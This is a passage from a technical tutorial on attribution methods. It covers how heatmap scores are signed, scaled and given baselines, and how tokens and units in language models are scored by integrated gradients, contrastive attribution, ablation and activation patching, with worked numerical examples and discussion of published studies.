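| Each map divided by its largest absolute score | 1, −1, 0 | 1, 0.25, −0.5 |
| Both maps divided by 4 | 1, −1, 0 | 0.01, 0.0025, −0.005 |

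Map A's highest score is 100 times map B's, but min-max scaling shows both at full brightness. It also shifts zero, which appears as 0.5 in map A but would appear as 0.33 in map B, where a pixel shown as 0.5 has a score of 0.01.

With absolute values, the pixels that scored 4 and −4 look identical. Min-max scaling always maps the smallest value to 0, so map B's middle pixel becomes completely dark even though its score was not zero. Dividing each map by its own largest absolute score keeps the signs and the zero, and discards only the overall size. Map B looks much weaker only if both maps are divided by the same number.

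### Why absolute values became common

Simonyan and colleagues used the slope's absolute value because a large slope of either sign means that a small change to the pixel can affect the class score. They expected such pixels to lie on the object. For colour photographs, they used each pixel's largest absolute slope across the three colour channels.

Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, advise choosing between signed and absolute values according to the dataset. In MNIST, the digits are always white on black, so a positive slope consistently means that making the pixel whiter would raise the class score. In ImageNet, an object can be lighter or darker than its background. A classifier may recognise a white ball on a dark background and a dark ball on a white one equally well, but brightening the ball increases the contrast in the first photograph and reduces it in the second.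 The slopes then have opposite signs, although the ball matters in both. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures for ImageNet.

This is a good argument for taking the absolute values of slopes, but a weaker one for contribution scores. With a white baseline, a dark ball has both a negative slope and a negative xᵢ − bᵢ, so its score is positive. A contribution's sign depends on the baseline, as the black and grey pixels showed earlier, but for a fixed baseline it shows whether a pixel raised or lowered the output.

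Smilkov and colleagues also point out that multiplying slopes by pixel values hides black objects, as in the earlier killer whale example. They recommend clipping the largest values, because a few pixels often have far larger slopes than the rest, and found a limit at the 99th percentile sufficient.

SmoothGrad averages each pixel's slope over noisy copies of a photograph because slopes can change sharply between photographs that look the same to people. The result depends on whether absolute values are taken before or after averaging. If a pixel's slope is 3 in one noisy copy and −3 in another, averaging first gives 0, while taking absolute values first gives 3.

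A related method, VarGrad, uses the variance of the slopes over the noisy copies instead of their average. A variance is never negative, so the scores have already lost their sign before they are drawn as a heatmap. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports a finding that VarGrad captures the model's higher-order derivatives rather than its gradient. In a linear model, for example, the slopes are the same in every noisy copy, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however large its weight.

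### Do heatmaps depend on what the network learned?

The choice between signed and absolute values was central to a dispute that began in 2018. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) reported that explanations of networks with random weights looked much like those of trained networks, and were also similar by numerical measures. That would be a serious fault in the explanation methods, since a network with random weights has learned nothing.

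Sundararajan and Taly, two of the inventors of integrated gradients, replied in *A Note about* (2018). They blamed Adebayo and colleagues for ignoring the signs of the scores and for including pixels that match the black baseline, which integrated gradients always gives a score of zero, whatever the network.

A small example shows how much these choices can matter. Take two black pixels and two white ones, with a black baseline:

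| | Black | Black | White | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained network | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Random network | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

The rank correlation between the two rows is 0, but taking absolute values raises it to 1, entirely because of the black pixels. When Sundararajan and Taly corrected both choices, the scores from the trained and random networks were uncorrelated.

Sundararajan and Taly also printed the sum of the raw scores under each heatmap. By completeness, this sum approximates the difference between the network's raw output for the digit and for a black image. Readers can therefore see when two heatmaps that look alike have different totals. Sundararajan and Taly acknowledged that more work was needed on how people interpret such pictures.

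Adebayo and colleagues took up these objections in a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). Its model randomisation test replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and compares the new heatmap with the original. The researchers randomised all the layers at once, each layer on its own, or successive layers cumulatively from the output towards the input.

In the layer-after-layer version, the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input still showed the outline of a bird after several stages. The rank correlation between absolute scores also stayed high, but the correlation between signed scores fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So the signed scores distinguished the networks, but someone looking at an absolute-value heatmap could easily have missed the difference.

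A second test used networks trained on randomly shuffled labels. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that, for most methods, the resulting maps of a handwritten 0 looked very similar to those from a properly trained network. According to the paper, only two methods fully passed both tests, and the numerical measures sometimes detected changes that were not visible in the maps.

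Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, agree that the missing signs distorted some of the results, but they also criticise the test itself for favouring the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients over guided backpropagation. When they instead covered parts of photographs with blurred patches and measured the effect on the prediction, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did substantially better than the three favoured methods.

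One reason is that noise does well on the randomisation test. Researchers often compare the heatmaps with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is close to 1 for similar images. For two unrelated patches with the same mean, it equals

C / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of the two patches and C is a small constant, commonly 0.0009 for values between 0 and 1. If both standard deviations are 0.2, the SSIM is 0.0009/0.0809, or about 0.01. A method that produced nothing but random noise would therefore appear to respond strongly to the network's weights.

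Rescaling the maps doesn't remove this advantage. Binder and colleagues prove that maps with no correlation between patches still get very low SSIM values among maps normalised in the same way. But rescaling does change the SSIM values. If the standard deviations in the example were 0.001 instead of 0.2, the SSIM would be about 0.998, and two unrelated maps would count as nearly identical.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a good explanation should change little under some randomisation of a network's weights. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no set of weights in the upper layers can make the lake matter. When they randomised the layers above the twelfth in an image network, LRP still highlighted the outline of a fish and not the lake. In ResNet-34, where some connections skip over layers, randomising one layer left many class scores nearly unchanged, so a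 faithful heatmap should change little too.

They conclude that the test is unsuitable for ranking methods. A high similarity between absolute maps may be due to discarded signs, pixels at the baseline or unchanged lower layers, and a low similarity may be due to noise. Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports an "absolute rank correlation" between the maps before and after randomisation, and takes the low values as evidence that its maps show what the model sees.

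### An LRP rule that loses the sign

Some methods discard signs while calculating the scores, so a heatmap can't show them whatever colours it uses. One is α1β0, a common version of LRP. At each unit, it divides the output among only the positive incoming signals, in proportion to their size.

These fractions are never negative, so multiplying by them can't change a sign. Every nonzero feature score therefore has the same sign as the output.

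Take a network with two hidden units:

f = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(3x₂)

| Input | Output | Contributions of x₁, x₂ | α1β0 scores of x₁, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 | 3 | 5, −2 | 2.5, 0.5 |
| x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 | −1 | 1, −2 | −0.5, −0.5 |

The contributions are gradient × input. For the first input, the hidden units have values of 6 and 3. The second unit's signal to the output is negative, so α1β0 assigns the whole output of 3 to the first unit. That unit received 5 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so x₁ gets a score of ⅚ × 3 = 2.5 and x₂ gets ⅙ × 3 = 0.5. The score for x₂ is positive although x₂ lowers the output by 2. For the second input, x₁ gets a negative score although it raises the output.

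Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) had already found this problem before their study of circles and squares, using a test with known answers in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*. They generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 points. The values were departures from the usual temperature for the season, with the same correlations between places as in real observations. They defined the output as the sum of a separate effect for each point. Each effect followed a curve made of straight segments and was zero when the temperature at that point was normal. With a baseline of zero, the correct score for a point is therefore its effect.

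A network with six hidden layers trained to predict the output explained just over 99% of its variation in 100,000 test maps, compared with 65% for a linear regression. Mamalakis and colleagues then correlated each method's scores with the correct ones.

| Method | Compared with | Typical correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad | correct scores | about 0 |
| Gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion, LRP-z | correct scores | about 0.8 |
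| LRP α1β0 | absolute values of the correct scores | 0.58 in one example |

LRP-z, a version of LRP that keeps negative signals, gives the same scores as gradient × input for a network of this kind. The test was for contributions, so the gradient's low correlations don't mean that its slopes were wrong.

The 0.58 is a generous figure because Mamalakis and colleagues removed the signs from the correct contributions before calculating it. In that example the network's output was positive, and α1β0 gave the whole Atlantic positive scores although the region's correct contribution was negative. In another example the output was negative, and α1β0 gave no point a positive score.

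The α1β0 rule uses only positive signals, but in a deeper network it can also highlight features that lower the output. Mamalakis and colleagues compared its scores with the absolute values of their answer key, and then with a version in which they had set the negative scores to zero. The correlations were consistently lower with the second version, so the rule was mixing support and opposition throughout the test data. When they applied it to a linear model, it picked out only the supporting features. The example with two hidden units shows why a deeper network is different. There, x₂ gets credit because it supports one hidden unit, although its larger effect runs through the other.

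Mamalakis and colleagues divided each heatmap by its largest absolute score before drawing it. This keeps every score's sign, leaves zero at zero, and can't affect a correlation.

### Recent studies

Many researchers still discard signs and rescale each map separately. For example, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, compared 13 attribution methods on eight image networks. They took absolute values and applied min-max scaling to every map so that their tests would measure where in the image the scores fell rather than how large they were.

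The reason is sensible, but absolute values don't suit all of their tests. One of them, *faithfulness correlation*, removes sets of pixels and compares the sums of their scores with the changes in the output. Suppose map A, with scores of 4, −4 and 0, comes from a linear model with a baseline of zero. Removing each pixel in turn lowers the output by 4, −4 and 0, so the signed scores have a correlation of 1 with these changes. The absolute scores, 4, 4 and 0, have a correlation of 0. Nishankar and colleagues found that this test did little to separate good methods from bad ones, and the missing signs may partly explain why.

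Taking absolute values can also affect the location test, which measures the share of a map's total that falls inside the object's outline. If the object in map A is the first pixel, the share is 100% when negative scores are set to zero but 50% with absolute values. Grad-CAM, which uses a late layer of the network to highlight broad regions, already sets negative values to zero. Most of the gradient-based methods don't, so the absolute values of their negative scores count towards the total. On the network ResNet-50, Grad-CAM and VarGrad tied for first place at 0.58, compared with about 0.18 for a random map. Grad-CAM's 0.58 is the share of supporting evidence inside the outline, but VarGrad's can't be read that way because its scores have no sign to distinguish support from opposition.

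Other researchers drop the negative scores. Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, did so in a benchmark of 17 methods because some produce only positive scores. They also normalised each map separately because some of their tests use fixed thresholds. They warn against storing the maps at lower numerical precision because this rounded some maps to zero everywhere.

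*Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (Shankar, von der Malsburg and Padó, 2026) shows how much the treatment of scores can affect a scientific result. In a 1999 experiment, people looked at a picture of a boy, a cake and some toys while listening to a sentence. They tended to look at the cake before hearing it mentioned if the sentence began "the boy will eat", but not if it began "the boy will move".

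Shankar and colleagues asked whether attribution scores follow the same pattern. They used four versions of CLIP, a model that measures how well a caption matches a picture, and calculated how much each part of the picture contributed to the match. Their measure was the score of the cake, or the corresponding object in each of 18 pictures, minus the average score of the other objects. They tried four treatments of the scores:

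| Treatment | Models with a significant effect before the object was named |
|---|---|
| Negatives set to zero, total scaled to 1 | 4 of 4 |
| All scores shifted so that the lowest is zero | 3 of 4 |
| Softmax (exponentials, scaled to a total of 1) | 2 of 4 |
| None | 0 of 4 |

With the raw scores, the estimated effect was in the wrong direction in three of the four models, though not significantly in any of them. Shankar and colleagues conclude that negative scores are unreliable, or at least uninformative for this task.

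However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the negative scores. Adding the same amount to every object's score doesn't change the difference between one object's score and the average of the others, so a shift alone would have given the same results as no treatment. Since the treatment gave effects in three models, the scores must also have been rescaled, and that may account for much of the improvement. The untreated scores can also be much larger for some pictures than for others, so a few pictures may dominate the average.

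Shankar and colleagues excluded a fifth model after inspecting its maps, because the object that should have attracted attention had a negative score as soon as the verb appeared. A heatmap that sets negative scores to zero would make that object look merely irrelevant.

### One scale for many maps

Scaling each map separately doesn't matter when only the location of the high scores is used. To start separating an object from its background, Simonyan and colleagues took the pixels in the top 5% of each map as samples of the object and those in the bottom 30% as samples of the background. Multiplying all the scores in a map by 100 would not have changed which pixels they selected. A test that checks only whether the highest-scoring pixel lies on the object is also unaffected.

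Scaling each map separately misleads readers who compare the strength of two maps. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) gives the example of a map for "banana". A photograph full of bananas has high scores almost everywhere, so scaling makes each high score look less remarkable. In a photograph with no bananas, scaling brightens any small scores. The two maps can therefore look alike. The paper proposes normalising every map with the same scale, based on scores from a large set of photographs, so that a map can be bright all over or entirely dark.

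On a shared scale, weak maps lose their detail, as the temperature map measured from 2025 would have done if all four maps had shared a scale. A few extreme scores can also darken the whole collection unless researchers clip them, using the same limit for every map. Researchers can show each map twice, once on its own scale and once on the shared one. Or they can scale each map separately and print its highest and lowest scores beside it, along with the sum of all its scores if the method is complete.

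Even when heatmaps share a colour scale, equal colours mean equal amounts only if the scores use the same method, model, output scale and baseline.

### What to report

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attribution scores, and they do not present it as an agreed standard.

| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| R1 | The model, the output explained, and whether scores apply to one input or an average |
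| R2 | What counts as a feature, and every change to the scores before display |
| R3 | The baseline or reference distribution |
| R4 | How the method represents absent features, or how it alters the input |
| R5 | The path from the baseline, or the way of choosing sets of features |
| R6 | Which axioms the method satisfies and which it does not |
| R7 | The number of steps or samples, the random seeds and the size of the error |
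| R8 | The result of at least one sanity check |
| R9 | At least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability |
| R10 | Known weaknesses that may apply |

R2 covers whether the scores are signed or absolute, and whether the researchers normalised, clipped, smoothed, thresholded, combined or recoloured them. This information also matters for R8, because integrated gradients can pass the randomisation test with signed scores and fail it with absolute ones.

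Sarpong and Commey's own sample report, which covers integrated gradients on an image classifier, leaves some of this out. It specifies the blurred baseline and the 200 steps along the path, but its entry for R2 is only "pixel-level attribution". A more useful entry would be "One score per pixel, summed over the three colours; signs kept; clipped at the 99th percentile of absolute scores across all images; one colour scale for all images, with zero in white."

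## Words in a language model: scoring a vector with one number

Language models split text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and represent each token by a list of numbers, a vector called its *embedding*. Attribution methods score every number in that vector, so a token has hundreds or thousands of scores, compared with three for a colour pixel. Nobody can interpret those scores one by one, so programs combine them into a single score for the token.

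Suppose each embedding has just two numbers. One word's vector is (2, −1), and the output's slopes with respect to those numbers are always 1 and 2.

| Way of condensing | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input, summed | 2 × 1 + (−1) × 2 | 0 |
| Length of the gradient | √(1² + 2²) | 2.24 |
| Mean of the gradient | (1 + 2)/2 | 1.5 |
| Contribution from a baseline of (1, 1), summed | (2 − 1) × 1 + (−1 − 1) × 2 | −3 |

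The same word looks irrelevant in the first row, looks important in the second and appears to lower the output in the last. The length of the gradient measures sensitivity. It is the output's rate of change when the vector moves in the direction that increases the output fastest, so it can't be negative. The two sums measure the word's contribution, each relative to a different baseline.

Some researchers mix the two approaches. *DBR* (2025), a method for making language models rely less on superficial cues, calculates integrated gradients from an all-zeros baseline and then takes the length of each word's list of scores. Here that list is (2, −2), which has a length of 2.83 even though the two scores add up to zero.

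The mean of the slopes has a different fault, because the sign of each number in an embedding is arbitrary. We can flip the sign of the second number in every embedding and adjust the model to match, without changing any prediction. The word's vector is now (2, 1) and the slopes are 1 and −2. Gradient × input is still 0 and the length of the slope vector is still 2.24, but the mean has changed from 1.5 to −0.5.

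If a word consists of several tokens, their scores need combining too. Signed contributions add up, but gradient lengths don't, because two tokens with gradients of length 3 and 4 have a joint gradient of length 5, not 7. In *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) therefore use either the squared length, which does add up (9 + 16 = 25), or the sum of the absolute slopes.

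### What stands for a missing word

A contribution score also needs a baseline vector to represent the word's absence, and none of the usual choices is a natural zero. In the example, a baseline of (0, −2) would have given a score of +4 instead of −3.

| Stand-in | What it is | Did it occur in training? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero vector | An embedding of all zeros | Not as a word |
| Padding token | Filler that brings short texts up to a common length | Often, but models normally ignore it |
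| Mask token | A marker for a hidden word that the model must guess | Yes, in models trained to fill gaps |
| Average vector | The mean of all the token embeddings | Not as a word |
| Deletion | The word disappears and the text closes up | The remaining words did, but perhaps not in that combination |

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the zero vector as a baseline by arguing that training tends to give less important words shorter vectors, so a word with no importance would have a vector of zeros. They admit that the zero vector isn't a valid input. Their argument is about the typical lengths of embeddings and doesn't show how a particular model responds to a vector of zeros.

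Two papers give conflicting reasons why padding may be a poor baseline. *Sequential Integrated Gradients* (2023) argues that the padding embedding is untrained and could happen to lie close to a real word, while *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) suggests that training may have changed it. The second paper also measured a model's output for texts made only of mask tokens or only of padding tokens. With 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for masks and 1.12 for padding, which favours the mask. But with a single token, the outputs were 1.36 and 1.40, so neither was close to zero.

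The mask token is the most plausible way to represent a missing word, but only in models that learned to use it. Models that generate text from left to right generally have no mask token. Masked diffusion language models do, because they generate text by gradually filling in masked positions.

*Sequential Integrated Gradients* masks one word at a time and leaves the rest of the sentence in place. By completeness, the scores for the entries of that word's vector add up to the word's occlusion score when the mask replaces it. Calculating that occlusion score directly takes only one extra run of the model.

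Deletion needs no special token. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a passage's influence by how the probability of the answer changes when they remove the passage. But deleting "not" from a sentence leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning, so deletion does not simply remove information. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) instead keeps the word's place in the prompt and lets any token in the vocabulary fill it, in effect using a reference distribution.

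Researchers don't always choose a baseline themselves. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used Captum's default baseline for integrated gradients. For another method, it replaced every token with token 0, which is just the first entry in a model's vocabulary. In GPT-2's vocabulary, that entry is an exclamation mark.

### Planted shortcut words

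Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, tested how much these choices matter by planting words that gave away the answer. They used two sets of film reviews, labelled positive or negative, and a set of Wikipedia comments, labelled toxic or not. Into copies of some texts they inserted made-up words such as "#0" and "#1", and set the label to match. There were three kinds of shortcut:

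- A single word determined the label.
- A word determined the label only if a second special word was also present.
- The order of two words determined the label.

The researchers trained BERT, a Google model from 2018, and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes words in sequence. On new texts containing the planted shortcut words, these networks were right at least 99.7% of the time. Networks trained without the shortcuts were right half the time, so the first networks' predictions must have depended on the planted words.

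The table gives the share of each method's highest-scoring words that were planted, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and shortcut. The scores explain raw outputs, not probabilities.

| Method | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 0.37–1.00 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient, mean | 0.20–0.60 | 0.38–0.45 |
| Gradient × input | 0.35–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
| Integrated gradients, zero vector | 0.67–1.00 | 0.29–0.59 |
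| Integrated gradients, padding | 0.67–1.00 | 0.14–0.79 |
| Integrated gradients, mask (BERT) or unknown-word token (LSTM) | 0.71–1.00 | 0.47–0.99 |

For BERT, the first two rows use the same gradients, but scoring each word by its gradient's length found nearly all the planted words, while scoring by the mean of the gradient's components found fewer than half. Integrated gradients also depended on the baseline. When one word was planted in the longer film reviews, the method found it 28% of the time with padding as the baseline, 59% with the zero vector and 99% with the mask.

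With BERT, gradient × input and integrated gradients from zero had identical results in all nine tests, probably because BERT standardises each token's vector before processing it further. Shrinking the vector towards zero then makes little difference to the later layers, so the zero vector is a poor stand-in for a missing token.

Even for BERT, LIME usually worked better when it replaced removed words with the unknown-word token instead of the mask. Bastings and colleagues suggest this is because training BERT for a specific task uses the unknown-word token but not the mask.

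The test favours unsigned scores in one respect. When the order of two words determines the label, one of them might count against the answer on its own. A signed method could correctly rank that word last and lose half the marks. But this can't explain the poor results with single planted words. Bastings and colleagues also report that in a film review without planted words, classified by BERT, "eastwood" scored highest by gradient length, lowest by gradient × input and in the middle by integrated gradients.

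### Tests on models that write text

More recent tests use generative models, where the output is the next token. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) ran their tests on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B with five datasets. They set some embeddings to zero at random, keeping high-scoring tokens more often, and measured how much the models' predictions changed.

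An earlier version of this test used each token's score directly as its probability of being kept. Huang and Chan found that this rewards methods whose scores are generally high. On film reviews, random scores kept about 80 words and got a result of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and got 0.089. Huang and Chan therefore raised each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method kept the same number of words on average.

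After this correction, the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT all beat random scores and performed almost equally well. They averaged 0.500 to 0.505 on one model, compared with 0.427 for random scores, and 0.458 to 0.467 on the other, compared with 0.365. When Huang and Chan removed high-scoring tokens instead, the four methods clearly beat random scores on only one of the models. Nearly all the methods ran with their software's default settings, so the close results don't mean that baselines and ways of condensing each vector to one number no longer matter.

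In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) planted evidence instead of shortcuts in 2,000 paragraphs, each of which joined a piece of a story to a scientific passage containing the answer to a question. They subtracted the scores on the story from the scores on the words that supported the answer. On GPT-J, LLaMA, Phi-3 and Qwen2.5, the difference was between −0.41 and −0.28 for integrated gradients and between 4.25 and 5.10 for their own method, HETA.

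These numbers are hard to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues say they rescaled each paragraph's scores to sum to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so after rescaling the difference could not exceed 1. Every word of the story counts against a method, while only selected words of the scientific passage count in its favour. A method that gave every word the same score would therefore usually get a negative result, and integrated gradients may not have done much worse than such a method.

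### Why this word rather than that one

The output needs a point of comparison too. A language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and much of the evidence for one word is also evidence for many others. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary scores tend to single out "from". That word helps to rule out continuations that don't fit the grammar, but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" instead of "crying" or "walking".

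Their *contrastive* scores explain the difference between two raw outputs, or *logits*, as in the example of the apple and the orange:

logit of the word written − logit of the alternative

Suppose three words of the prompt contribute the following amounts to each logit:

| Prompt word | "barking" | "crying" | "walking" | "barking" minus "crying" | "barking" minus "walking" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
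| stop | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| dog | 2 | −1 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| from | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

"Dog" supports "barking" on its own and over "crying", but it favors "walking" over "barking". "From" has the highest score for "barking" but doesn't affect either choice. Subtracting one candidate word's signed score from another's gives the score for the choice between them, but this doesn't work with gradient lengths. For example, if two candidate words' scores have the same gradient, (1, 2), each gradient has a length of 2.24, but the gradient of the difference between the scores has a length of 0.

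Contrastive scores also avoid an arbitrary choice between logits and log-probabilities. Adding the same amount to every logit changes no probability, so a score for one logit can include an effect that all words share, like the offset in the DNA model. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) compared scores for a token's logit with scores for its log-probability, and the two rankings of the prompt's tokens had an average correlation of only 0.57. A contrastive score is the same on both scales because the difference between two logits equals the difference between the corresponding log-probabilities.

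Yin and Neubig asked ten graduate students to guess which of two words GPT-2 had predicted. The students were right 61.4% of the time with no explanation, 64.0% with ordinary gradient × input and 65.6% with the contrastive version. The improvement is small, but contrastive scores also agreed better with the rules of grammar. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" should be the evidence against "herself". Arras and colleagues built a similar test for BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3, in which the subject of the sentence should account for the choice between two verb forms.

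In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used contrastive attribution to study mistakes by small Qwen3 models. They explained the logit of the first wrong token minus the logit of a token that would have corrected the answer, so a positive score supports the mistake and a negative score opposes it. In one case, the prompt forbade commas, but the smallest model wrote one. The word "commas" did not have a negative score in that model, but its score was clearly negative in a larger one.

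For most of the instruction-following, coding and agent mistakes that Tan and colleagues analysed, the scores showed a recognisable fault, such as too little weight on a relevant word. Many mathematical mistakes remained unexplained. The researchers could find a suitable pair of tokens for only 17% to 41% of failures, depending on the benchmark, so the results may not hold for the rest.

They also found that scores became more negative overall in larger models, and took this as evidence of genuine improvement. Part of that change follows from how the scores are calculated. They roughly add up to the logit difference, which became more negative because the larger models preferred the right token more strongly. The change in the score for "commas" is better evidence, because the total doesn't determine how it is divided among the words.

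### Comparing scores across an answer

Each token a model writes becomes part of the input for the next one, so the scores for the tenth token cover the prompt and the nine answer tokens before it. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. The model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total absolute score, the question 25%, the system prompt 10%, and the tokens that mark the structure of the conversation the remaining 36%.

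Percentages like these are a poor way to compare tokens of an answer. If a prompt word adds 1 to the log-probability of each of two answer tokens, and the absolute scores total 4 for the first token and 10 for the second, the word's share is 25% for the first and 10% for the second, although its contribution is the same. Leaving out the structural tokens when rescaling the scores, as Tan and colleagues do, also changes the percentages.

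Contributions to log-probabilities are easier to compare, because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) uses this sum as the output to explain, which gives each prompt token one score for the entire answer. Nguyen's example is a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". Suppose that the baseline replaces only the prompt, and that three of its words contribute these amounts:

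| Prompt word | "Le" | "chien" | "est" | "noir" | Whole answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 4 |
| dog | 0.2 | 4 | 0 | 0.1 | 4.3 |
| black | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 4 | 4.1 |

We can compare numbers within any row or column because they have the same unit, method and baseline prompt. "Est" has low scores throughout because it is fairly likely after "Le chien" even without the real prompt. Totals for answers of different lengths are less comparable, because a longer answer's total includes more log-probabilities.

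In the table, "French" contributes little to "noir" because the earlier words of the answer already show that it is in French. But without "French" in the prompt, the model might never have written those words. The score for "noir" leaves out this indirect effect because it measures only what the prompt adds once the earlier words are in place.

Nguyen describes someone investigating a false statement in a model's summary of a document. The document may have contributed to the statement even if the summary's own earlier words get most of the score. To find out which parts of the document contributed, Nguyen recommends scoring only the document and keeping the earlier words at their actual values, so that they score zero. When Nguyen did this for the 120 questions, about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens changed.

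That still misses any influence that reached the false statement through the earlier words. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) traces this indirect influence back to the prompt. On Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, its method outperformed scoring each output token separately in all 40 comparisons on two datasets, by 11% on average. The comparisons measured how the output changed when the researchers altered high-scoring parts of the input.

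Adding and comparing amounts also depends on completeness, which is not guaranteed in every language model. OLMoE is a *mixture-of-experts* model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. The selection can switch abruptly along the path from the baseline, and the slopes don't capture these jumps. With 200 steps, the median gap between the sum of the scores and the change they should add up to was 47% of that change. Keeping the selection fixed reduced the gap to 17%.

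For 91% of the output tokens tested, removing tokens in order of their scores had more effect than removing them in random order. So the scores can help identify which words mattered most for one token of an answer, even when they don't add up to the expected total. But they are a weak basis for saying that a word mattered twice as much for one token as for another.

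## Units inside a language model: zero, average or swapped activations

Researchers also score the parts of a language model to find out which ones produced its answer. A part, or *unit*, can be a single neuron, an attention head (which moves information between tokens) or a whole layer. Its output on a prompt is its *activation*. To score a unit, researchers replace its activation with a stand-in value, let the later layers run as usual, and record how much the model's output changes. This is occlusion inside the network, with the stand-in value as the baseline.

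There are three common stand-ins:

- *Zero ablation* sets the activation to 0.
- *Mean ablation* sets it to the unit's average over a dataset.
- *Activation patching* takes the value from a run on another prompt. Many papers call this *resample ablation* if the other prompt is a random one, and *counterfactual ablation* if someone wrote it to differ from the first in one relevant way.

The table shows two units that each add twice their activation to the output. A score is the output with the actual activation minus the output with the stand-in.

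| | Activation | Average | On another prompt | Score against zero | Score against average | Score against other prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 1.0 | 10 | 0.4 | 8 |
| Unit 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Unit 1 has a large effect under zero ablation but very little under mean ablation. Unit 2 is off, so it looks irrelevant under zero ablation but strongly negative under mean ablation. As with the grey pixels, the minus sign comes from the baseline, because the unit's weight is positive but its activation is below its average.

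*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both a unit's average activation and its deviation from that average. Mean ablation removes only the deviation. Unit 1's zero-ablation score of 10 is the sum of 9.6 from the average and 0.4 from the deviation. For unit 2, the two parts are 6 and −6, so its score is 0.

The part of a zero-ablation score that comes from the unit's average activation can depend on arbitrary choices in how the network is built. We could subtract 4.8 from unit 1's activation on every prompt and add a constant 9.6 to the next layer. Every prediction would stay the same, but zero ablation would now give 0.4 instead of 10, much as moving the zero of the pixel scale changed the heatmaps of digits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero an arbitrary value for a similar reason, and repeats its main experiments with averages as a check.

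Zero may also be a value that the unit never takes. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) repeat a warning that such values can break a model even when the unit is unimportant. Averages have the same weakness, because a unit that is always either 0 or 6 never takes its average value of 3. Hanna and colleagues still consider averages a reasonable choice in practice.

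### Swapped words and random noise

Activation patching often restores an activation instead of removing it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe three runs. The first uses a normal prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and stores the activations. The second uses a corrupted prompt, which no longer leads to "Paris". The third repeats the corrupted run with one unit's activation restored from the first. The score measures how much of the original answer comes back, and they usually scale it so that 0 means none and 1 means all.

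"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of corrupting a prompt. One replaces the important words with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", and the other adds strong random noise to the embeddings of those words. On 145 pairs of factual prompts, the highest scores in the middle layers of GPT-2 XL were two to five times as high with noise as with swapped words. With noise, the scores peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggested that the model retrieves facts there, but the peak was barely visible with swapped words.

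The two corruptions also picked out different attention heads in GPT-2 small when the task was to complete sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" with "Mary". Noise gave a negative score to a head that, according to earlier research, helps with this task.

Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings. On ordinary prompts, the heads that copy the answer directed 0.58 of their attention to the right name. With noise, they split their attention between the two names, 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring an earlier group of heads recovered the full preference for the right name after a name swap (a score of 1.04), but only about half of it after noise (0.49). Zhang and Nanda call this evidence tentative, but recommend swapping words whenever a suitable replacement exists.

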